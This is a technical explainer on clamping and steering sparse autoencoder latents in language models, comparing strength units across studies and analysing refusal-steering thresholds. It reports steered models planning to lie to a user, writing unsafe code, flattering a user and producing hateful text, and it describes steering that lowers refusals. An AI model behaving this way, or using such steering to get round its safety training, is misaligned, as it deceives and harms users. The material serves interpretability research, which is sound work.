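# How the strength of clamping a sparse autoencoder latent changes a language model's output

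## Sparse autoencoder latents and what clamping does to them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a trained language model to split that activity into many separate parts that people can name, called latents. One latent might respond to text about a particular bridge, another to bugs in computer code. Clamping means holding a latent at a fixed value while the model writes, whatever the text is about. This shifts the output, often towards the concept the latent seems to represent, by an amount that depends on the value. Anthropic made the technique widely known in May 2024 with a version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Most careful measurements across different clamping values came later, on smaller models whose internals are public.

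### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A decoding program picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the model again. All of the model's text is produced this way, so changing the model's internal computation can affect the text only by changing the next-token probabilities.

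Between the input tokens and the probabilities sits a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, up through the stack, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

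Here $h$ is the vector, known as the residual stream. Attn is attention, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a block that transforms each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block.) At any layer, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. A researcher can therefore easily alter the stream by adding another vector at a middle layer. The later layers receive the sum, and nothing in it distinguishes the researcher's vector from what the earlier layers added.

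Attention carries information only forwards through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Steering LLMs?* with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model cannot distinguish the two meanings at the word "bar" because the words that distinguish them come later. For the same reason, a vector added at an early token can influence every later token but no earlier one.

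### What the autoencoder computes

Reading concepts off a model's individual neurons mostly fails, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, which Barez and colleagues stress is still a hypothesis for large models, is superposition: the model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, and gives each concept a direction in the vector space instead of a neuron of its own. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a residual stream vector $x$ and computes a list of numbers, one for each $i$:

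$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then builds an approximate copy of $x$ from the list:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

A latent, which many papers call a "feature", is one unit $i$ of this list. The number $f_i(x)$ is its activation on that token. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. Researchers usually scale $d_i$ to length one, so an activation of 7 adds a vector of length 7.

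With that scaling, training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for every unit of activation. The simplest case shows what the price does. Suppose that $x$, apart from the constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, consists of an amount $a$ of a single decoder direction. The best activation is then the non-negative $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which works out as

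$$f = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

Representing any amount below $\lambda/2$ would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error, so the activation is exactly zero. This is roughly why a latent is inactive on most tokens. The ReLU prevents it from going negative. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and in each of them fewer than 300 were active on an average token. In the largest, that is less than one latent in 100,000.

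The formula also shows that a latent that fires comes out too low, here by $\lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues list this "shrinkage" among the limitations of their method. Newer designs largely avoid it. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves the encoder's number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, while a Top-k autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest numbers. Jørgensen and Hansen use JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. A raw activation of 10 is not comparable across these designs, or across models whose residual stream vectors differ in length.

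The autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never perfect. In the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, it explained at least 65% of the variance of the residual stream, leaving up to 35% in the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$.

Latents come out of training without labels, so researchers infer a label for each one from the passages on which it fires most strongly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that an autoencoder often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers commonly have another language model do the labelling. These labels describe what activates a latent, but Templeton and colleagues note that a latent could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model. Clamping a latent is a way to test whether it has a function.

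### The natural maximum

Raw activations have no common scale across latents, so researchers usually measure clamping strength relative to each latent's natural maximum, the largest activation it reaches on a reference dataset without intervention. A strength of 3 means clamping the latent to three times that value. Templeton and colleagues use this unit, with the autoencoder's training data as the reference dataset.

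Measuring strength relative to a latent's natural maximum is reasonable because that maximum marks something like the clearest instance of the concept in the data. For four latents, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, judge how well roughly a thousand activating passages per latent fitted the latent's label. The passages with the strongest activations all fitted well, and those with weaker activations fitted less well. A strength above 1 sets the latent higher than any passage in the data did.

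A latent's natural maximum, the highest activation found in a sample of text, is a fragile measurement. A single odd passage can set it, and searching more text can only raise it. Rare latents may have few activations to measure. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports running 10 million tokens through an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. About 15% of the latents never fired, so they have no natural maximum on that data, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

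Sources also use different datasets. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page of statistics for each latent, bases its page for one Gemma 2 9B latent on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens (about 3.1 million tokens) from a corpus called the Pile. For a Llama 3.1 8B latent, it uses a sample of the same size from a different corpus, SlimPajama. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) scales its interventions to the largest activation on its own 1,755 evaluation prompts. "Twice the maximum" in that study is probably a smaller push than twice the maximum over a full training corpus, since a small set of prompts is unlikely to include a latent's most extreme activation.

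### One clamp, step by step

Take a latent $j$ and a target value $c$, which is the clamping strength times the natural maximum. At every token position, the procedure of Templeton and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Run the layers up to the one where the autoencoder sits, as usual, and take the residual stream vector $x$.
2. Encode $x$ to get the activations of all the latents.
3. Decode them into the copy $\hat{x}$, and keep the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
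4. Overwrite the activation of latent $j$ with $c$, and leave all the others alone.
5. Decode the edited list.
6. Add $e$ back, and put the result $x'$ in the place of $x$.
7. Run the remaining layers on $x'$ to get the next-token probabilities.

Most of this cancels. The copy and the edited copy differ in one term only, so

$$x' = x + (c - f_j(x))\, d_j$$

Clamping a latent moves the residual stream along a single direction, $d_j$, by the amount the latent's activation falls short of its target. If the latent's natural maximum is 5 and the strength is 2, the target is $c = 10$. The clamp then adds $10\,d_j$ on a token where the latent is inactive, and $6\,d_j$ where its activation is already 4.

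Without the error term, the later layers would receive the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real vector, and any change in the output could come from the lost 35% as well as from latent $j$. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) raises this concern about interventions that substitute the reconstructed vector, and avoids it by using only the decoder direction. Adding the error back has the same effect, since $e$ drops out of the final formula.

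Many studies skip the encoder and add a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, $x' = x + c\,d_j$. This is identical to clamping wherever the latent is inactive, which is nearly everywhere on a prompt unrelated to the concept. The two methods differ once the model starts writing about the concept, because the lower layers then activate the latent themselves. Adding puts the fixed vector on top of that activation, while clamping holds the total at $c$. Clamping to zero is still an intervention, since it removes the latent from any token where it would have fired. The target can also be negative, even though the encoder never outputs a negative number, and this pushes the residual stream the opposite way along $d_j$.

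The clamp applies to both the prompt and the text the model generates. Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same procedure, include the special token that marks the beginning of the sequence. By the time the model produces its fiftieth word, attention in the layers above the clamp draws on many positions that all carry the altered value. For any given text, the layers below the clamp compute the same values as they would without it, so the clamp affects them only through the words it has already caused the model to write.

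### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known case is latent 31,164,353 in the largest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its natural maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

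Anthropic then put a clamped model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, the model would advise a user with $10 to spend it on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. No instruction in the prompt told the model to bring up the bridge, and its weights were the same as those of ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet.

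These examples are good evidence that the latent has the kind of effect its label suggests. The researchers chose the label from passages where the latent was active but clamped it on prompts where it was inactive, so the effect could have failed to match the label. A latent for errors in code also had effects that fit its label. Clamping it to a large positive value on a correct program made the model invent an error message, while clamping it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have given without the bug. However, all of these examples were hand-picked and used strengths that worked, so they don't show how the output changes at lower or higher strengths.

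### From no effect to collapse

Clamping a latent at low strength barely changes the text. At higher strengths, within a range that is often narrow, the text is both coherent and about the latent's concept. Above this useful range, the output becomes repetition or gibberish that hardly depends on the prompt. Templeton and colleagues mention that at extreme values the model may repeat the same token indefinitely.

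The same pattern appears when the steering vector doesn't come from an autoencoder. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies the effect of adding a multiple of the difference between the average residual streams on two sets of prompts. Too small a multiple leaves the behaviour unchanged, and too large a one ruins the model's output. In a simplified model that can be analysed exactly, most tokens related to the target concept gain probability as the multiple grows, then peak and lose it to the few tokens that the vector favours most. The useful range corresponds to the multiples at which the related tokens have gained probability but those few have not yet taken over. The positions of the peaks depend on the prompt, so the limits of this range vary even for a single vector.

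## How the strength of a clamp is measured

### What a clamp adds to the residual stream

With a strength $s$, a natural maximum $m$, a current activation $f$ and a decoder direction $d$, a clamp changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{clamp}} = (s\,m - f)\,d$$

Adding uses one fixed coefficient $\alpha$ at every token:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{add}} = \alpha\,d$$

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of steering language models, describes both adding and clamping as standard interventions. With $\alpha = s\,m$, adding pushes further than clamping by exactly $f$, the latent's original activation, which is zero on most tokens.

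The choice between the two methods matters most at low strengths and on text that is already about the concept, which is the text that successful steering produces. On ordinary text $f$ should rarely exceed $m$, so the gap between the methods is at most about $1/s$ of the target value. At a strength of 10 that is a tenth, which is small next to the other uncertainties in this section. At a strength of 1 the gap can be as large as the target value itself. Suppose that $m$ is 8 and the model has just written a sentence on which the latent reaches 8 by itself. A clamp at strength 1 then adds nothing, while adding $8\,d$ takes the latent's total contribution to 16, twice its natural maximum.

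These formulas give the length of the push only if $d$ has length one, and some autoencoders have decoder vectors of other lengths. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector and call the product the activation. Guo and colleagues make the same correction when they convert 1, 2 and 5 times a latent's maximum into vectors to add. They also warn that they add these amounts to the latent's existing value rather than setting the latent to them, so "twice the maximum" in their experiments can leave an active latent at up to three times its maximum.

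### Units based on activations

Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of a latent's own maximum activation. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and found that the strength needed for an interesting effect varied from latent to latent. Part of that variation may come from the unit, which doesn't account for how large the added vector is compared with the vector it is added to. If two latents in the same layer have maximums of 2 and 40, a strength of 5 adds a vector of length 10 for the first and 200 for the second to the same residual stream.

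*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a different reference value, $a_{\max}$, which is the activation of whichever latent is most active on the start of the prompt. The method raises the steered latent's activation from $f$ to $f + s\,a_{\max}$, where $s$ is the steering factor. The paper describes this as similar to the method of Templeton and colleagues, but it adds to the activation rather than clamping it, and $a_{\max}$ usually belongs to an unrelated latent. If $a_{\max}$ is 60 and the steered latent's own maximum is 6, a factor of 1 adds ten times that maximum. The same factor also adds a different amount on a different prompt. However, $a_{\max}$ probably grows with the norm of the residual stream, so a given factor may transfer between layers better than a raw activation value would.

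There is a second difference: their published equation does not add the reconstruction error $e$ back. Written as a change to the original vector, the intervention is

$$\Delta = s\,a_{\max}\,d - e$$

At high factors the first term dominates. But even a factor of zero changes the residual stream, so this method is poor for finding the smallest strength that has an effect.

Two other studies use means where Templeton and colleagues use a maximum. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps latents linked to hazards to 1 or 2 times their mean activation on cases in which the hazard was real and was detected (true positives). *CorrSteer* (2025) adds each chosen latent's decoder vector, multiplied by the latent's mean activation over the samples on which the model succeeded at the task. That mean includes successful samples on which the latent was inactive, so it can be far below the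 maximum. Twice the mean may therefore be less than the maximum, and a weak result at that level is little evidence of what would happen at twice the maximum.

### Raw coefficients

Many papers report only $\alpha$. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses $\alpha = 5$ for every latent it tests, sampling 300 from each autoencoder. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) uses $\alpha = 50$ at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, after a search on 250 prompts. Readers can't tell from $\alpha$ alone which intervention is stronger. Latents also have different maximum activations, so an $\alpha$ of 5 is half the maximum of a latent that peaks at 10 and five times the maximum of one that peaks at 1.

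The scale of the model matters even more. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three models and chose the range of coefficients for each from the average length of its residual stream. The last column gives the largest coefficient in the range divided by that length.

| Model | Average length of the residual stream | Largest coefficient | Coefficient ÷ length |
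|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

The coefficients differ by a factor of 100, but their ratios to the length of the residual stream differ by a factor of only about 2. A coefficient of 10, the largest used in the Llama experiments, would be less than 1% of the length of Qwen's residual stream.

Raw coefficients are also hard to compare when researchers steer several latents together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three Qwen latents by adding the sum of their decoder directions, scaled by one coefficient. That sum has length 1.91, so a joint coefficient of −500 gives a push of length 955, nearly as large as the push from −1,000 on a single latent.

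### Fractions of the residual stream's length

The last column of the table is relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by a typical length $L$ of the residual stream at that layer. For a latent that is inactive on the current token, the conversion from multiples of the maximum is

$$r = \frac{s\,m}{L}$$

Some researchers set the strength directly as a multiple of the typical length of a residual stream vector. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) study models that describe another model's internal activity in words. To test whether the descriptions reflect a known concept, they add a vector for that concept at layer 12 of Qwen3 8B. They scale it to a multiple, usually 1, of the median length of residual stream vectors at that layer. Their vectors come from contrasting passages rather than an autoencoder, but the same unit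 can be used for any direction.

A "typical length" depends on which tokens are included. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figure of 1,577 for Qwen is a mean over the prompt, including the chat template's formatting tokens. The mean over the text that the model generates is only about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 is therefore a relative strength of 0.63 by the first average and 1.19 by the second.

Simple geometry shows which average describes the actual distortion better. If the added vector is perpendicular to the residual stream, as two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually nearly are, the stream becomes longer by a factor of

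$$\sqrt{1 + r^2}$$

This gives 1.18 for $r = 0.63$ and 1.55 for $r = 1.19$. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.57 for a single latent at −1,000. They attribute the difference from 1.18 to the shorter vectors on generated text. Bazzani and Mossing use a median, which is less sensitive than a mean to a few tokens with very long vectors.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, multiply the added vector by the length of each token's own residual stream vector. This gives every token the same relative strength, so they don't have to choose an average. A constant coefficient changes short vectors proportionally more than long ones. A clamp works like a constant coefficient, except that it also subtracts the latent's current activation.

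Relative strength doesn't reflect how active a latent gets on real text. A value of 0.5 could be twice one latent's maximum activation and twenty times another's. It also doesn't reflect the direction of the change. Bazzani and Mossing dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, single latents, groups of latents and random directions led to different kinds of output even when the researchers matched the overall distortion.

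*Look Before You Steer* (2026) proposes one reason why direction matters. If two latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of $q$, adding $\alpha$ times the first also shifts the reconstruction of the second by about $\alpha q$. With a similarity of 0.3, adding 10 times the first direction shifts the second by about 3. The paper measures how hard a latent is to steer by the smallest coefficient that gives a fixed improvement in behaviour, and uses crowding among decoder directions to predict that coefficient. So two latents in the same layer with identical maxima could need different strengths.

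These units also don't specify the token positions at which the latent is steered. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every position, *CorrSteer* steers from the last prompt token onward, and Guo and colleagues steer only at the last prompt token. A strength that works at one position may be too much when applied at all of them. Comparing strengths across two papers therefore requires at least the latent's maximum activation, the length of the residual stream vector and the positions steered, but most papers give only one or two of these.

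### Converting the Eiffel Tower latent

All the numbers needed for a conversion are public for one latent, which represents the Eiffel Tower. After Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration, an open project used this latent to try to get the same behaviour from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is number 21,576 in an autoencoder at layer 15, and its natural maximum is 4.77. On the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*, the length of the model's residual stream roughly equals the layer number, so at layer 15 it is about 15.

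Templeton and colleagues' two main examples used 5 and 10 times the maximum. For the Eiffel Tower latent, on a token where it is inactive, these strengths give

$$r = \frac{5 \times 4.77}{15} \approx 1.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = \frac{10 \times 4.77}{15} \approx 3.2$$

The added vector would be 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the residual stream. At the upper end, again assuming that the vector is perpendicular to the stream, the model's own computation would make up 9% of the squared length of the result. The later layers could not produce sensible text from that. Coefficients above 20 (a little over four times the maximum) almost always gave gibberish, and the best results came at about twice the maximum, where the added vector was about half as long as the residual stream.

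The length of 15 is the least reliable number in this estimate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report an average length of 35 for the same model at layer 19, where the layer-number rule would give 19. Their average includes the formatting tokens, which probably accounts for much of the difference. If the typical length at layer 15 were higher in the same proportion, it would be about 28, and a clamp at 5 to 10 times the maximum would have a relative strength of about 0.9 to 1.7. This is still a very large push, though smaller than the first estimate.

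### Why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated ten times the maximum

With its Golden Gate Bridge latent clamped to ten times the latent's natural maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge in coherent sentences. The Llama model produced gibberish at less than half that multiple. These are multiples of two different maxima, and what the later layers receive depends on $s\,m/L$, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger model is more robust. A latent whose maximum is small relative to the residual stream can be clamped to a higher multiple before the change to the stream becomes large.

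Anthropic clamped, while the Llama figures above come from adding. This can't explain the gap, because at ten times the maximum the two methods differ by at most about a tenth.

For Claude, half of the needed conversion is known. Before training their autoencoders, Templeton and colleagues rescaled the model's activity so that the average squared length of a residual stream vector equals its number of dimensions, $D$. A typical length is therefore around $\sqrt{D}$. As a purely hypothetical case, let $D$ be 10,000, which makes $L$ equal to 100, and let the bridge latent's maximum be 5. Then

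$$r = \frac{10 \times 5}{100} = 0.5$$

In this case, ten times the maximum would be the same relative strength that worked best for the Eiffel Tower latent. The ratio $m/L$ would be 0.05 for the bridge latent, compared with about 0.32 for the Eiffel Tower latent, so a maximum about six times smaller relative to the residual stream would explain the whole discrepancy. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Anthropic has not published the numbers that would confirm it.

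Two rough arguments suggest a lower ratio in Claude's autoencoder. First, if $k$ latents with perpendicular directions and equal activations made up a vector of length $L$, each activation would be $L/\sqrt{k}$. The Llama autoencoder was built to have 64 latents active per token, which gives $0.125\,L$. Claude's autoencoders had an average of just under 300 at most, which gives $0.058\,L$, about half as much. This applies to ordinary activations, and maximum activations may not follow the same rule. Second, the autoencoder's size may also lower the ratio. One latent for San Francisco in Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest, which contains the bridge latent, and each of the eleven may carry only part of what the original did.

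Shrinkage could contribute too. Templeton and colleagues used a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 5$, which in the simplest case lowers the recorded value of every active latent by 2.5. In the hypothetical example, a recorded maximum of 5 would then correspond to a true maximum of 7.5, and a clamp at ten times the recorded maximum would be only 6.7 times the true maximum. The Llama autoencoder selects a fixed number of latents instead of using a sparsity penalty, so it should have little of this bias.

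Together, these effects could plausibly explain a severalfold difference, but they don't rule out real differences in tolerance. Claude 3 Sonnet may tolerate a given relative strength better than an 8-billion-parameter model does. The bridge latent's decoder direction may also be unusually uncrowded, which would make it easier to steer according to *Look Before You Steer*. And Anthropic selected its examples, so the bridge latent may be unusual even among Claude 3 Sonnet's latents.

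Two undisclosed figures would largely settle this: $D$, which Anthropic withheld along with the rest of the model's size, and $m$, the bridge latent's maximum in the rescaled units. If $10\,m/\sqrt{D}$ were near 0.5, the difference in units would explain most of the puzzle. If it were near 3, Claude's text would have stayed coherent at a relative strength that destroys the Llama model's text. The median length of Claude's residual stream would also help, because a few very long vectors can raise the average squared length and make $\sqrt{D}$ larger than the length at a typical token. The relative strength at a typical token would then be higher than the formula gives.

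Researchers could test this explanation without Anthropic's figures by taking many latents with widely different maxima from one layer of an open model and clamping each at increasing values until the text breaks down. If the explanation is right, the highest tolerable multiple should be roughly proportional to $1/m$, while the highest tolerable relative strength should vary much less between latents.

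## The strength at which effects first appear

In Claude 3 Sonnet, clamping a latent to its natural maximum usually wasn't enough to bring its concept into the text, even though the passages that activate a latent that strongly are clear cases of the concept. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required values outside the range they had observed on the autoencoder's training data. They suspected that this was because a clamp raises one latent without the related latents that would normally be active alongside it.

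### Strengths that worked in Claude 3 Sonnet

| Strength | Latent | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Assistant persona | Answered questions in a more human-like way |
| 2 | Internal conflict | Revealed a word that it normally claims to have forgotten |
| 5 | Transit infrastructure | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| 5 | Unsafe code | Wrote code with a buffer overflow and never freed its memory |
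| 5 | Sycophantic praise | Lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented a common saying |
| 5 | Secrecy | Planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user |
| 10 | Golden Gate Bridge | Described itself as the bridge |
| 20 | Hatred and slurs | Alternated between racist tirades and condemning itself for them |
| About ±100 | Latents in general | Produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely |

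The effects appeared at these strengths, but they may also appear at lower ones. For example, the threshold for the transit latent could be 5 or 1.5. The examples also involve very different amounts of change, since mentioning a bridge once is a much smaller departure from normal behaviour than claiming to be one.

Clamping the hatred latent to 20 times its maximum activation can still produce readable text, but a lower strength may have been enough to produce the effect. If 20 times was necessary, one reason could be that Anthropic had trained the model not to write hateful text, and a weaker clamp didn't override that training.

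Some directions may have no usable threshold. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts that they could steer with latents and built a vector for each from a handful of contrasting prompts. They tuned each vector's multiplier by hand to the nearest 0.1, raising it when the output showed no meaningful change and lowering it when the output became nonsense. For five of the seven concepts, they found no multiplier that steered the model usefully.

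### Thresholds for refusal in open models

*Look Before You Steer*, a 2026 workshop paper by Khan and colleagues, has a formal definition. Let $B(\alpha, j)$ be a score for some behaviour when the researchers add $\alpha$ times the decoder direction of latent $j$, and let $B(0)$ be the score without steering. The threshold is the smallest coefficient that raises the score by a fixed amount $T$:

$$\alpha^*(j) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, j) - B(0) \ge T\}$$

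The behaviour in this study is refusal. The researchers measured the share of 100 prompts from SALADBench, a collection of safety-relevant requests, that the model refused. They set $T$ at 0.10, or ten more refusals per hundred prompts. In pilot runs, rephrasing the prompts had moved the rate by only 3 or 4 points. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

The tested latents came from the 300 whose activity differed most between safety-relevant prompts and neutral text, excluding any whose direction barely changed the model's next-token probabilities. The thresholds below therefore describe latents that already looked likely to affect refusal, rather than a random sample. The medians and means leave out latents that never reached the threshold.

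| Model and layer | Latents tested | Never reached the threshold | Median threshold | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | 3 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger autoencoder | 100 | 11 | 3 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | 3 | 3.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | 5 | 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | 5 | 6.11 |
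| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | 5 | 6.71 |

At layer 20 of the 2B model, no latent reached the threshold at a coefficient of 1 or below. Of the 88 that reached it, 23 did so at 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10. A much larger share of latents reached the threshold at layer 20 of the 9B model, which the researchers describe as far easier to steer, but those latents needed a slightly higher coefficient on average.

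A latent that never reaches the threshold on this grid may still affect the model's output. At layer 36 of the 9B model, where nearly half the latents never reached it, a coefficient of −20 lowered refusals substantially.

### Why crowded latents may need less

The researchers measured crowding by averaging the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the 50 nearest to it. Latents in crowded neighbourhoods tended to have lower thresholds. The rank correlation between crowding and threshold was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (−0.546), followed by layer 22 of the 2B model (−0.512). It was weaker at layer 20 of the 2B model (−0.288) and at both Llama layers (about −0.2).

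They propose that steering a latent also shifts its neighbours, and that the effects add up if the neighbours promote refusal too. In support, they found that the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as aligned with a "refusal direction" as the neighbours of latents that were hard to steer.

However, the number of neighbours a latent has doesn't change the vector that the later layers receive, which is $\alpha$ times the decoder direction. "Recruiting" a neighbour is just another description of that vector. Crowding can therefore lower the threshold only if the later layers respond to the region of directions where the neighbours lie. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the researchers defined the refusal direction as the average decoder direction of the latents they had selected. A latent surrounded by other selected latents will almost automatically have neighbours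 close to that average. Crowding may therefore only indicate that a latent points in roughly the same direction as the refusal latents, and it might predict nothing for a latent whose neighbours concern unrelated topics.

Crowding predicts only how latents rank by threshold. On held-out latents, a regression on crowding and two related measures explained almost none of the variation in the size of the threshold. The correlation is also weaker in deep layers. It was −0.327 at layer 36 of the 9B model and indistinguishable from zero at layer 24 of the 2B model, where the text broke down over much of the grid.

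The results for Qwen3 8B fit the mechanism even less well. Among the 98 latents that reached the threshold, crowding was unrelated to the threshold's size. Across all 113, the correlation was positive (about 0.28), because the 15 that never reached the threshold tended to be the crowded ones. The researchers say that crowding predicts whether a latent is steerable at all, but the relationship is the opposite of the one their mechanism implies. They attribute the result to the autoencoder's training method, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, together with a filter that removed unusually large activations from the training data. The Llama autoencoders also used BatchTopK and showed the expected negative correlation, so the training method alone can't explain the result.

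### Problems with the measured thresholds

It is unclear what a coefficient of 3 means in this study. In the published equation, the coefficient multiplies the decoder direction, so a coefficient of 3 adds a vector of length 3 if the direction has length one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average residual stream length of 772 in Gemma 2 2B, so the relative strength would be 0.004. It seems unlikely that such a small addition changes 10% of answers, or that an addition of length 20 ruins the text, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the same model with coefficients of up to 400.

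The researchers' explanation for the failure at layer 24 suggests that the coefficients use a different unit. They write that the norm of the residual stream is about 2.5 times as large there as at layer 22 (188 against 75), so the same coefficients applied 2.5 times more force. This would follow only if their code multiplied the coefficient by that norm. But then a threshold of 3 would mean adding a vector three times as long as the residual stream vector, which should destroy the text. The numbers would fit best if the coefficients were multiples of each latent's natural maximum activation, though the paper describes no such scaling. Until the unit is known, the medians of 3 in Gemma and 5 in Llama are not evidence about which model is easier to steer.

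The grid of coefficients is also coarse. A recorded threshold of 5 means that 3 was too little, and a latent that needed 5.1 is recorded as 10, so the means in the table are too high. The smallest coefficient tested is unclear, because the paper lists 0.25 and 0.5 but elsewhere calls 1 the smallest non-zero coefficient.

The refusal counts come from a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". When the researchers checked 160 outputs against an independent judge, 98% of the refusals the search flagged were real, but it found only 57.5% of all refusals because it missed those without a stock phrase. If it misses the same share at every strength, a measured rise of 10 percentage points requires a true rise of about 17. The researchers conclude that their thresholds are probably too high. This is plausible, but the thresholds could also be too low. If steering turns polite evasions into explicit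 refusals, the count rises even though the model refuses no more often.

Excluding broken outputs can also produce a false threshold. The researchers removed any output that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20 this removed about 24% of outputs. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts without steering. If steering adds no refusals but turns 20 of the other answers into gibberish, the refusal rate among the remaining outputs is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the latent is counted as reaching the threshold. This could happen in practice, because short formulaic refusals may well remain intact under steering more often than long helpful answers do.

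The study doesn't include a comparison with random directions of the same length, so it's unclear how much of the rise comes simply from disturbing the model. Its controls, shuffling the crowding scores among latents and leaving out one predictor at a time, test the correlation rather than the thresholds. The thresholds can be used to roughly rank latents within one layer, but I wouldn't rely on their absolute values.

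### A threshold in the model or in the measurement

As the clamping strength rises, a model's next-token probabilities can shift long before its text does. Suppose that clamping raises the probability of the word "bridge" at each position from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The word would still appear in only about 5% of 50-token answers, so a researcher who read ten of them would probably not see it. If the decoding program always picks the most probable token, the text stays the same until a different token becomes the most probable, and then it changes abruptly.

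Researchers usually measure concept probability by counting how many sampled answers contain the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that this count can stay nearly constant while the underlying probability rises, because the concept's tokens are still too rare to be sampled.

Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling problem, but the curve can still look as if it has a threshold. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with vectors from contrasting prompts. They asked it yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as statements typical of a psychopathic persona, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A mathematical model in which steering shifts the log-odds of the behaviour in proportion to steering strength, on top of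 the effect of examples in the prompt, predicted the results at held-out strengths very well (average correlation 0.98).

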